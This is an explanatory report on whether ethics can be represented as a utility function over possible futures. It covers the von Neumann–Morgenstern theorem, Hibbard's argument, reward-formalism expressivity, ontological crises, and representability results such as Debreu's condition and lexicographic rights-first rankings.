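# Writing morality as a general and adaptable utility function over possible futures

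## Futures, rankings and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each of a set of options, with higher numbers for better options. Economists use utility functions to describe what a consumer or an investor wants. Moral philosophers, and more recently AI researchers, have asked whether a single utility function could express all of ethics. Its options would be possible futures, each a complete course that events might take, and the number would represent how good that future is. A utilitarian can write such a function in outline by adding up everyone's wellbeing. Whether a utility function can express every other moral view is much less obvious, and depends on what exactly counts as a future, a ranking and a number.

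A possible future, or history, is a complete course of events, including both the acts people perform along the way and the state in which things end up. Consequentialists already use "consequences" about this broadly. Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, counts everything that will happen in the world if someone performs the act. If helping a child with her homework leads her to become president and avert a nuclear war that would have destroyed an island, the island's existence a thousand years later is a consequence of that help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts the act itself as one of its consequences. So two futures can end in the same state and still differ because somebody lied to get there in one of them.

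### Three futures and two moral views

A ranking is a relation, "at least as good as", between futures. It is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A ranking is complete if, for any two futures, at least one is at least as good as the other. Two futures are equally good when each is at least as good as the other.

One of Vallentyne's examples is small enough to check by hand. Three actions lead to three futures, in which Jane, Mary and John have these amounts of wellbeing:

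| Future | Jane | Mary | John | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| B | 33 | 33 | 33 | 99 | 33 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

Suppose one person ranks futures by their total wellbeing, and another by the wellbeing of the worst-off person in each. The first ranks A and B equally, with C below both. The second ranks B first, then C, then A. Both rankings are complete and transitive, but they agree only that B is better than C.

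A utility function represents a ranking if it orders the futures exactly as the ranking does. For a finite set, we can construct one by giving each future the number of futures that it is at least as good as, including itself. On the total view, A and B get 3 and C gets 1. On the worst-off view, B gets 3, C gets 2 and A gets 1. This method works for every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set, whatever moral ideas lie behind it, and only such rankings have a utility function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers can be compared, so a utility function would order even futures that the ranking leaves uncompared. Transitivity is necessary because if A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, A's number would have to be larger than itself.

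The word "utility" can mislead because utilitarians also use it to mean wellbeing. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 in the worst-off view show only the order of the futures, not amounts of wellbeing or of anything else. A utility function also doesn't have to rest on one simple principle. *Fake Utility Functions* argues, in response to readers who had looked for a single rule from which all ethics would follow, that the function can have as many terms as there are things that matter.

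### Why order is not enough

Numbers that record only positions in a ranking are ordinal. Any other numbers in the same order work equally well, as long as no choice involves chance. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. Suppose that someone who holds the worst-off view must choose between C for certain and a lottery with an even chance of A or B. With utilities of 1 for A, 2 for C and 3 for B, the lottery's average utility is 2, the same as C's. If B gets 100 instead of 3, the average is 50.5, well above C's. If A gets 0 and B stays at 3, the average is 1.5, below C's. All three utility functions represent the same ranking of A, B and C, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which option to choose.

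A cardinal utility function also represents how far apart the futures are. In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure this. His method assigns 0 to the worst future and 1 to the best, then finds the lottery between those two that is exactly as good as the future in the middle. A cautious holder of the worst-off view might accept a gamble in place of C only if it gave at least a three-quarters chance of B, with A otherwise. C then has a utility of 3/4. If A is instead set at 1 and B at 5, C must be 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the gaps are fixed. Any two such functions *u* and *u′* therefore satisfy *u′ = a·u + b* for some constants *a* and *b*, with *a* positive.

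Mary, the worst-off person in C, has 10 units of wellbeing, which is about three tenths of the way from 0 to 33. The difference between that and 3/4 comes from a judgement about moral risk, and someone who ranks the futures in the same order could judge that risk differently.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ramsey's method takes for granted that a lottery is as good as the average of its prizes. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this from conditions on the ranking itself. They began with a ranking of lotteries and laid down four axioms:

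- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if one lottery is at least as good as another, and that one at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Continuity*: if a lottery lies between a worse one and a better one, some mixture of the worse and the better is exactly as good as it.
- *Independence*: replacing one prize in a lottery with a better one, while leaving all the chances and the other prizes alone, makes the lottery better.

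Continuity implies that a modest gain can justify a small enough chance of any future, however bad. This holds even when the bad future is one's own death and the gain is ten dollars, which sounds wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the axiom by pointing out that people do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, although crossing carries a small chance of death. Independence is easier to accept in a simple case. If B is better than C, then "B on heads, A on tails" is better than "C on heads, A on tails", because the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads.

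By the theorem, a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function *u* on futures ranks them by expected utility:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(F_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to future $F_i$. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high, and *u* is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof also has to treat a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives the proof in a form that a computer can check.

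The theorem adds numbers that one may average to an ordinal ranking. The ranking still comes first, and the function only summarises it. The axioms do not restrict the prizes to money or the preferences to selfish ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on which goals a machine's reward signal can express, states the theorem for lotteries over histories. The economist John Harsanyi had applied it to ethics long before. In a passage that *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes, he held that a person's impersonal preferences, if rational, must satisfy axioms equivalent to these. *Measure of Morality* (2025) builds a mathematical theory of egalitarian ethics on the same foundation.

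Utilities from different rankings cannot be compared without a further assumption, because each ranking has its own zero and unit. This limit matters a good deal for ethics. For example, the zeros and units alone do not determine whether a utility of 0.75 on the worst-off view is higher than, lower than or equal to 0.75 on the total view.

### What is good and what one may do

A ranking of futures puts them in order from worse to better, but it does not by itself make any action forbidden. Moral philosophers therefore separate the theory of the good from the theory of the right, which concerns what people may and may not do. *Value Theory* (Hurka 2014) explains that only voluntary actions can be right or wrong, whereas any state of affairs can be good or bad. For example, the pain someone suffers in an unforeseeable accident is bad, although no one acted wrongly.

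Consequentialism connects the two. It is the view that an act's rightness depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something related to it, such as a general rule. Consequentialists can accept different rules for which acts are permissible. Under the maximising rule that Vallentyne describes, an act is permissible only if its consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative. Someone who combines this rule with the total view may bring about A or B but not C. Critics object that the rule is too demanding, because in most situations it leaves a person hardly any permissible choices and little room to favour a friend or a child. Some consequentialists therefore prefer a satisficing rule, which requires only that the consequences be adequate, for instance no worse than those of doing nothing. If doing nothing would leave a total of 70, then C, with 80, is also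 permissible.

The utility function is the same in both cases, but the moral verdicts differ. A function over futures therefore gives no verdicts until someone adds a rule for choosing, and anyone who claims that "morality is a utility function" has to name that rule. Most opponents of consequentialism also need a theory of the good because, as Hurka notes, they accept some duty to produce good outcomes. But they may also hold that killing one innocent person is wrong even when it would save five, and philosophers dispute whether the ranking can include such a duty.

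### Hibbard's statement

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first posted in 2014), a book on how to instruct machines more capable than their makers, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard starts with a problem with rules. A police robot that must neither injure a human being nor allow one to come to harm sees a gunman aim at a victim. Whatever the robot does, it may break its rule. Hibbard instead gives a number to each of nine outcomes, from 0 if both people die to 1 if nobody is shot. For each action, he multiplies these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities and adds the results. Shooting at the gunman comes to 0.764 and holding fire to 0.36, so the robot shoots. This method gives the robot a decision where the rule did not, but only because Hibbard chose numbers that put the victim's survival ahead of the gunman's.

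Hibbard then argues that any ethical system that yields complete and transitive preferences among possible human histories can be expressed as utility values for those histories. His histories are finite sequences of actions and observations, so they can be arranged in a single list, possibly an endless one. The counting recipe still works for such a list if each history counts for a shrinking weight (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) instead of one. The restriction is needed because, as *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) notes, some complete and transitive rankings of larger sets have no utility function. Hibbard deliberately names only two of the four axioms. He defines the utility of a lottery as the average utility of its prizes, and the resulting ranking of lotteries automatically satisfies the other two, continuity and independence.

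The argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. Many functions represent the same ranking of histories but rank lotteries differently, as the gamble between A and B showed. Someone who takes Hibbard's shortcut therefore gets an arbitrary ranking of lotteries, unless their ethics already includes views about risk, in which case those views have to satisfy continuity and independence. An ethics needs only two of the conditions to compare futures known for certain, but it needs all four if it is for people who do not know what will happen.

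Both conditions are open to dispute, especially completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It argues that a reasonable person may have no answer about which is better, and reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires one. Having no answer is different from thinking the two equally good. Hibbard illustrates the distinction with a voter who may know nothing about two candidates, or may know them well and find them equally suitable. His practical reply to the objection is that societies already decide how much to spend on one person's schooling and another's health, and that if people fail to give a powerful machine their complete preferences, something other than people will fill the gaps.

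That is a reason to complete a ranking, but not evidence that morality already contained a complete one. If "preferring" just means choosing, preferences are automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement behind the choice, and on that view a forced choice may have no preference behind it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that when a choice is hard because people have no preference, machines that learn from human decisions cannot infer people's values from what they chose.

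Transitivity has fewer opponents, and they usually argue from cases in which different considerations stand out in different comparisons. A buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on looks might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why such judgements must be transitive. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and that if the comparison really changes something about a car, a full description of the car should mention it. Hibbard again argues on practical grounds, because an agent with circular preferences may find no option it prefers to all the others.

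### Generality and adaptability

If both conditions hold, the format is general enough to express a great many moral theories. This generality does not settle whether a particular function written in the format can adapt, so that its guidance changes suitably with circumstances, evidence or moral understanding.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years to collect a set of consistent moral principles covering every possible situation. It will then enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time, precisely and without reconsidering. If the principles require it to maximise pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. A format that could express every moral theory would not help the person who has to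 answer the genie, because the danger is in committing forever to a theory that may be mistaken.

*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that the makers of advanced AI build a constitutional mechanism instead of attempting a final answer of that kind. The mechanism would protect the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, along with a minimum of welfare for every being that already counts morally. Within those limits, the AI would spread its confidence over many value systems and revise the spread as new moral evidence came in. One could describe such a machine as following a single function with revision built in, or as repeatedly replacing one function with another.

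## Whether to rank states, histories, lotteries or policies

How many moral views a utility function can express depends first on what it assigns numbers to. Suppose a dying woman asks her brother to give her savings to a sailing club, and he promises to. After her death he gives the money to a hospital. In a second history she dies without mentioning the money, and he gives the same sum to the same hospital. Suppose also that nobody else ever learns of the promise, and that a century later the two worlds are alike in every detail. A function of end states must give both histories the same number, while a function of whole histories can give the first a lower number because that history includes a broken promise.

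Someone who wants to rank end states could add a permanent record of broken promises to the description of the state. This works, but only by copying part of the history into the state, and somebody has to decide beforehand which parts to copy. Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they reward a machine step by step. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), designers cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise through such rewards unless they carefully engineer the machine's inputs.

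### From single steps to policies

Reinforcement learning trains a machine through numerical rewards for what it does. The machine learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a particular environment, a policy produces a lottery over histories. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formats for stating which policies are better. For every pair of formats, they worked out whether one can produce, in every environment, all the rankings of policies that the other can. Four of the formats form a ladder:

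| What gets a number | How a policy gets its score | A preference that the row above cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Expected sum of the rewards for each step, with later ones discounted | – |
| Whole histories | Average over the histories it may produce | Treat two kinds of case alike |
| Lotteries over histories | The number given to its lottery | Give two people a fair chance |
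| Policies | Its own number | Be ready to act well in a situation that never arises |

The first gap appears in an example that Subramani and colleagues adapted from earlier work, to which this report adds a moral story. An official sees applicants from the north and the south in turn, and grants or refuses each request. Granting everyone and refusing everyone are equally good, because both treat the regions alike, and favouring either region is worse. Rewards for single decisions cannot produce this ranking. Granting everyone and granting only northerners differ only in southern cases, so the first policy ranks higher only if granting a southerner's request gets more reward than refusing it. But ranking refusing everyone above granting only southerners requires the opposite. A function of histories can produce the ranking by giving 1 to every history with uniform decisions and 0 to the rest.

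The choice between ranking histories and ranking lotteries matters when fairness depends on people's chances. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered a good that only one of two people can have. If their claims are equal, many people think it better to toss a coin than to give the good to either of them directly. A function of histories gives both outcomes the same number, so the coin toss, as an average of the two, gets that number too. A function of lotteries can give the even chance a higher number. Bradley and Stefansson (2023) point out in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that this common judgement undermines Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which relied on averaging.

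The obvious reply is to describe the histories more finely. Winning a fair toss and receiving the good by favouritism are different courses of events, and a function of histories could value them differently. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefansson grant that this reply is partly right, but it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a complete ranking of lotteries that no function of histories can express must violate continuity or independence, at least if only finitely many histories are possible. Subramani and colleagues therefore doubt that someone who accepts both axioms, and who judges policies by their lotteries, would gain much from ranking lotteries or policies instead of histories.

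Ranking policies, rather than only lotteries over histories, matters to anyone who cares about character. Suppose two guards work for forty years without anyone offering them a bribe, but the first would have refused one and the second would have taken it. Their policies produce the same lottery over histories, so only a function of policies can rank the first guard higher. Someone who thinks morality concerns only what happens, or might happen, does not need this distinction.

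Even assigning numbers to policies cannot express every moral view. Someone might hold that any reduction in the risk of killing comes before any gain in wellbeing, however large. Some rankings of lotteries with this structure have no utility function. Only a ranking of policies that doesn't require numbers can express everything that the other 16 formats can.

Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that respond only to the present state, but keeping a promise usually means remembering it. The four steps of the ladder still hold when policies may use memory, but some other parts of the ordering do not. A few results also need numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer can store. For example, applying an arbitrary function to the total of step-by-step rewards is as expressive as a function of histories, but only because a suitable total can encode the whole history in a single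 number. Subramani and colleagues also suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formats in general, so a designer may have to give up some generality to get a machine that works.

Later work adds detail to this account without overturning it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) surveys eleven ways of representing goals and rates eight of them as more expressive than ordinary step-by-step rewards. It also restates the main theorem of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, that step-by-step rewards can represent a ranking of histories if and only if the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse their order. A promise does reverse the order, since the hospital may be the better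 recipient if the brother has promised nothing, but the sailing club is the better recipient after the promise.

### Requisite variety and the judge's state of mind

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from cybernetics, the study of control and regulation. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system can cope with varied disturbances only if its own responses are varied enough. Aliman and Kester treat the moral cases a machine may meet as the disturbances, including cases an adversary designs to trick it. If people's moral judgments depend on something the utility function leaves out, the adversary can look for two cases that differ only in that respect, and the function will score them equally although people judge them differently.

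Aliman and Kester then ask what people's verdicts do depend on. They draw on the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, whose theory of dyadic morality holds that an act seems more immoral the more clearly an observer sees an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. On this theory the agent, the act, the victim and the observer all matter. Aliman and Kester also cite research in neuroscience according to which bodily feeling enters into every moral judgement. A classical utilitarian function *U(s′)* depends only on the resulting state *s′*. They propose a function that also takes the earlier state *s*, the act *a* and the judge *x*:

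$$U_x(s,a,s') = v_x\big(m_x((s,a,s'),B_x,P_x,E_x)\big)$$

Here $m_x$ is the judge's mental state when considering the case. It depends on bodily sensations $B_x$, past experience $P_x$ and what the judge perceives of the surroundings, $E_x$. The function $v_x$ turns this mental state into a number.

The part of the argument about missing inputs is sound, and the broken promise is an example. But that part also counts partly against their own formula, because the formula covers only a single step from *s* to *s′*. A promise made ten years earlier affects the result only if the state records it or the judge remembers it.

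Adding the judge's mental state is harder to defend, because we can use the law to work out how much variety a model needs only once we know what the model should match. Aliman and Kester want to match people's actual intuitions. Suppose a judge condemns an act more harshly when hungry. An accurate model of the judge should include the hunger, but under most moral theories its influence would be a mistake. The formula also gives each judge a separate function, so a society that wanted one ranking of futures would still have to combine these functions.

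### When the list of possible worlds changes

The formats so far take the set of states or histories as given. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learns that its description of the world was wrong. For example, a machine that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines through the motion of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its old function gives no number to any state in the new description, so it cannot plan until someone or something translates the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

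De Blanc rejects defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, even though these stay the same when its theories change, because the designers care about the room itself and the agent might learn to manipulate its sensors. He instead proposes a map $\phi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent values a new state by averaging the old utilities under that distribution. To find $\phi$, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the original model. The two models should also predict similar sensory data.

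De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor it believes has four squares. The corridor actually has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second square with the old second, the new fourth with the old third, and the new middle square with the old second and third at nearly equal probability. The translated utility function gives 1 to the new right end and 0 elsewhere, as desired.

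The goal was easy, though, because both corridors have a right end. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the new third square about 0.5 and the fourth square 1, so the agent would go to the fourth square, one step from the right end. Whether that is correct depends on whether the designers cared about the distance from the right end, rather than the left, and this can't be determined from the structure of the two models.

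Moral concepts run into the same difficulty. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so people could rank outcomes by the number of deaths without deciding which one mattered. Doctors and lawmakers later had to choose, and better predictions could not have settled the choice. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

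### Giving value to propositions

Perhaps we should not have started with a complete list of worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its preferences assign each one a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy.

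In his main example, a history is worth 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history day by day can output 10 as soon as it finds a press. But if no press ever comes, the program runs forever, because no finite number of days rules out a later press. So although the preference is clear, the utility function is not computable, and reductive utility excludes it.

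Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, value attaches to propositions, such as "the brother keeps his promise". There need be no complete worlds underneath, because one can always add further detail to a proposition. The values only have to fit together. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, then

$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}$$

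where *P* is the agent's probability. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the brother keeps his promise and the club thrives, worth 10, and a 10% chance that he keeps it and the club closes anyway, worth 2. The proposition that he keeps his promise is then worth (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8.

For the button, the agent needs only a probability that it will ever press, which it can update each day. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 chance of never pressing, a 1/4 chance of pressing on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The situation is worth 0 at the start. After a day without a press, the chance of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the value falls to about −3.3. Pressing at once is worth 10, so the agent presses.

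This is closer to how people hold moral views, since hardly anyone who thinks it wrong to break a promise has assigned a value to an entire universe. But the numbers now depend on beliefs as well as values. Two people with the same morals would give "he keeps his promise" different numbers if only one of them expected the club to close.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of intelligent agents, reviewed Demski's essay and agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem. She objected that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hints at a solution, because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise their values. The computing problem can also recur. For example, if the button is pressed on day *n* when a randomly chosen computer program stops after *n* steps, a computer can calculate the probability of a press within any finite number of days, but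 not the probability that a press ever happens. Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate separate points about whether beliefs and utilities need worlds and whether utilities must be computable. His case against needing a list of worlds still holds, but his essay does not show that utility functions over worlds are unworkable.

### A function for every possible universe

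Kosoy had earlier tried the opposite approach, making the list so long that no discovery could fall outside it. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (Kosoy, 2015) begins with the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a multiverse containing every mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to define that collection precisely, so she represents universes as infinite sequences of zeros and ones and gives more weight to sequences that short computer programs can generate.

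Her example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent wants to maximise the number of gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. To let the agent care about gliders in any universe, Kosoy fixes a code that translates every sequence into a history of the grid, whether or not that history obeys the rules. The new function favours histories in which many cells obey the rules and many of those cells contain gliders. She suggests that human values would need a similar function, with the grid replaced by people's innate model of the world, which is mostly about humans, their emotions and their dealings with one another.

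Kosoy also treats the button differently from Demski. The later the button is pressed, the longer a history matches the one in which it is never pressed. The histories with a press are all good, but the history they approach as the press comes later and later is bad. Kosoy rules out utility functions like this by requiring that a limit be worth at least as much as the histories approaching it. Oddly for ethics, this requirement allows "Never kill" but excludes "Visit your mother some day", if there is no deadline and life is endless. Delaying the first killing further and further leads to a limit with no killing, which is better, while delaying the visit in the same way leads to a limit with no visit, which is worse.

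One reader of Kosoy's essay saw no strong argument for caring more about a part of the universe because a short program can locate it, and was unwilling to give zero weight to universes that no computer can simulate. Kosoy replied that a computable agent could not test for such universes. Another reader pointed out that most of the work may be in writing the code that finds gliders in real physics. For human values, the code would have to find people. Kosoy expects her approach to count anything that simple enough code translates into human terms, including a computer emulation of a brain. Philosophers dispute whether such an emulation deserves moral concern, and the simplicity of the code is not an argument for either answer.

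## Which rankings of futures can be given numbers

Whatever we choose to rank, a utility function exists only if real numbers can represent every distinction in the ranking. Completeness and transitivity guarantee this for some sets of futures but not for others, and some moral views that people hold give complete, transitive rankings that no utility function can represent.

There is always room when the futures fit into a list F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, even an endless one. Mathematicians call such a set countable. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, numbers the list one future at a time, choosing for each new future a number that fits with the earlier ones. For example, F₁ gets 0. If a later future is exactly as good as an earlier one, it gets the same number. If it falls between two neighbours, it gets the number halfway between theirs, and if it is better or worse than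 everything so far, it goes one above the highest number or one below the lowest. There is always another number between two different numbers, so the method never gets stuck. The shrinking weights that Hibbard's argument needed give the same result in a single formula:

$$u(F) = \sum_{n:\ F \text{ is at least as good as } F_n} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

If F is better than G, then F collects every weight that G collects, and also its own, which G does not.

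Even a ranking with strict priorities can be given numbers. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A visitor always prefers a seat further back, and if two seats are in the same row, she prefers the one further left. Numbering the seats from worst to best gives utilities from 1 to 2,000. Moving back one row adds 50, and moving along a row changes the utility by at most 49, so a seat further back always has a higher utility. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because a dictionary also orders words by the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

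### Debreu's condition

Many things that matter morally, such as how long a pain lasts, vary continuously. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list can contain them all, so neither method covers all of them. For a ranking of a larger set to be given numbers, there must be a countable set of landmark futures such that, whenever F is better than G, some landmark lies between them or is exactly as good as one of them. This condition goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor and to a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, describes it as well known to be necessary and sufficient.

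It is sufficient because the landmarks can be used to give each future a number. If the landmarks are listed as Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on, a future gets the weight 1/2ⁿ for each Zₙ it is at least as good as, and the same weight again for each Zₙ it is better than. Its number is the sum of these weights. If F is better than G, F gets every weight that G gets, plus at least one more from a landmark Zₙ that lies between them. If F is better than Zₙ, F gets the second weight and G does not. If F is only as good as Zₙ, then Zₙ is better than G, so F gets the first weight and G gets neither. For a ranking by total wellbeing, the landmarks can be futures whose totals are fractions, because a fraction lies between any two real numbers and all the fractions fit into one list.

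Debreu also showed that a complete and transitive ranking of points in ordinary space has a utility function if it is continuous, meaning that if F is better than G, every future close enough to F is better than every future close enough to G. The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom is about small changes in probabilities, not in the futures themselves. Some textbooks leave out Debreu's continuity condition. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) corrects a finance textbook by Fama and Miller that relied on completeness and transitivity alone. A ranking can meet both conditions and still have no utility function, even when the options are amounts of a single good.

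### Rights first, then welfare

Suppose someone thinks that rights always come before welfare. She rates the seriousness of a future's rights violations with a real number *r* from 0 to 1, based, for example, on how long innocent people spend in prison. Of two futures, the one with the lower *r* is better, whatever their welfare. If they have the same *r*, the one with more welfare is better. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it.

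The proof, which Dean gives for an abstract version, starts by assuming that such a function exists. For every level *r*, consider two futures with that level of violations, one with welfare 1 and the other with welfare 2. The second future must have the higher number, so there is a gap between their numbers. Now consider a less serious level *s*. Even the future with *s* and welfare 1 is better than the future with *r* and welfare 2, so the whole gap for *s* lies above the whole gap for *r*. The gaps therefore never overlap, and since each gap contains a fraction, each level of violations gives a different fraction. But there are uncountably many levels and only countably many fractions, so the function cannot exist.

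The argument needs only two levels of welfare. Letting welfare vary continuously as well just adds more futures, and the contradiction remains.

If she instead counts violations in whole numbers, the proof fails, because there are only countably many gaps to fill. A utility function for *n* violations and welfare *w* is then

$$u(n,w) = -n + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{w}{1+|w|}\right)$$

The second term maps every possible amount of welfare to a number between 0 and 1, so no difference in welfare can outweigh a violation. A future with no violations and a welfare of −99 gets 0.005, which is still more than the −0.005 for a future with one violation and a welfare of 99.

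The problem returns if she ranks lotteries by the expected number of violations first and expected welfare second. Let F have no violations and welfare 10, G no violations and welfare 5, and H one violation and welfare 0. Continuity requires some mixture of F and H to be exactly as good as G. But F is better than G, and adding any chance of H, however small, makes the mixture worse than G. The expected number of violations can also be any real number, even though the actual number is always whole, so the argument about separate gaps applies again and the ranking of lotteries has no utility function of any kind.

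If she averaged the values of *u* instead, she would get a different ranking. F gets about 0.955, G about 0.917 and H −0.5, so she would accept up to a 2.6% chance of a violation in exchange for five more units of welfare.

### Three repairs

One repair is to give each future a pair of numbers, (−*r*, *w*), and compare the second entries only if the first are equal. Averaging each entry separately also reproduces her ranking of lotteries. The drawback is that welfare hardly ever matters, because two real options almost never carry exactly the same expected violations, and a difference of one in a billion is enough to decide between them. Each further strict priority can also require another entry.

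A single hyperreal number can replace the pair. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive fraction. If ε is infinitesimal, then −*r* + ε*w* orders the futures exactly as the pair does, so welfare still matters only for breaking ties. The usual construction of the hyperreals needs the Axiom of Choice, which allows infinitely many selections without any rule for making them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, suggests that this kind of mathematics may be the most important use of the full axiom in economics. Replacing real values with hyperreal ones also gives up a guarantee of continuity. According to *Debreu-like properties of utility representations* (2008), real values ensure a continuous representation, although they exclude many structures that preferences can have.

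Incomplete rankings need a different repair, because no single function can represent them. We can use a set of utility functions and count F as at least as good as G only if every function in the set gives F at least as high a value as G. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the unanimity rule, and illustrate it with a parent who takes several children's preferences into account. In the earlier example with Jane, Mary and John, suppose one function measures total wellbeing and the other measures the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Then B is better than both A and C, but A and C are not comparable, because total wellbeing is higher in A and the worst-off person is better off in C.

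This differs from calling A and C equally good. If John gets one more unit in A, the new future is better than A but still not comparable with C. If A and C were equally good, the new future would be better than C.

A set of functions can express any transitive ranking, including the rights-first one. The set has one function for each future Z, which gives 1 to every future at least as good as Z and 0 to the rest. If F is at least as good as G, every function gives F at least as high a number as G. If F is not at least as good as G, the function for G gives 1 to G and 0 to F. But the set has as many functions as there are futures, so it is no shorter than the ranking it was supposed to summarise. And when the functions disagree, someone still has to decide what to do.

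### Infinitely many people

With infinitely many people, two principles that most people accept can contradict each other even before anyone tries to assign numbers to futures. The Pareto principle holds that a future is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Anonymity holds that reshuffling lives among the people in a future leaves it exactly as good as before. Ranking futures by total wellbeing satisfies both principles when the population is finite.

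Suppose infinitely many people are numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and everyone with a negative number has a life worth 1 while everyone else has a life worth 0. Raising the value of person 0's life from 0 to 1 is an improvement by Pareto. But if everyone then takes over the life of the person one place to the right, the result is the original future, so by anonymity the two futures are equally good. No ranking can therefore satisfy both principles, whether or not a utility function represents it.

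The usual response is to require indifference only to reshufflings that move finitely many people, which is called finite anonymity. In the example, nobody ever gets their own life back, however often the move is repeated. But we can't allow every reshuffling in which each person does get it back after some number of repetitions, because two of these can combine into one in which someone never does. Suppose one reshuffling swaps person 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and another swaps 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on. Doing either one twice gives everyone their own life back. Doing the first and then the second, over and over, sends the life of person 1 to person 3, then to 5, then to 7, and it never returns. So we have to choose which reshufflings to allow together. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, finds that the largest possible collections involve free ultrafilters, which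 mathematicians can prove exist but nobody can construct explicitly.

Some rankings of futures satisfy both finite anonymity and Pareto, but the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function can represent such a ranking. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) reports that the result holds even if there are only two possible levels of wellbeing.

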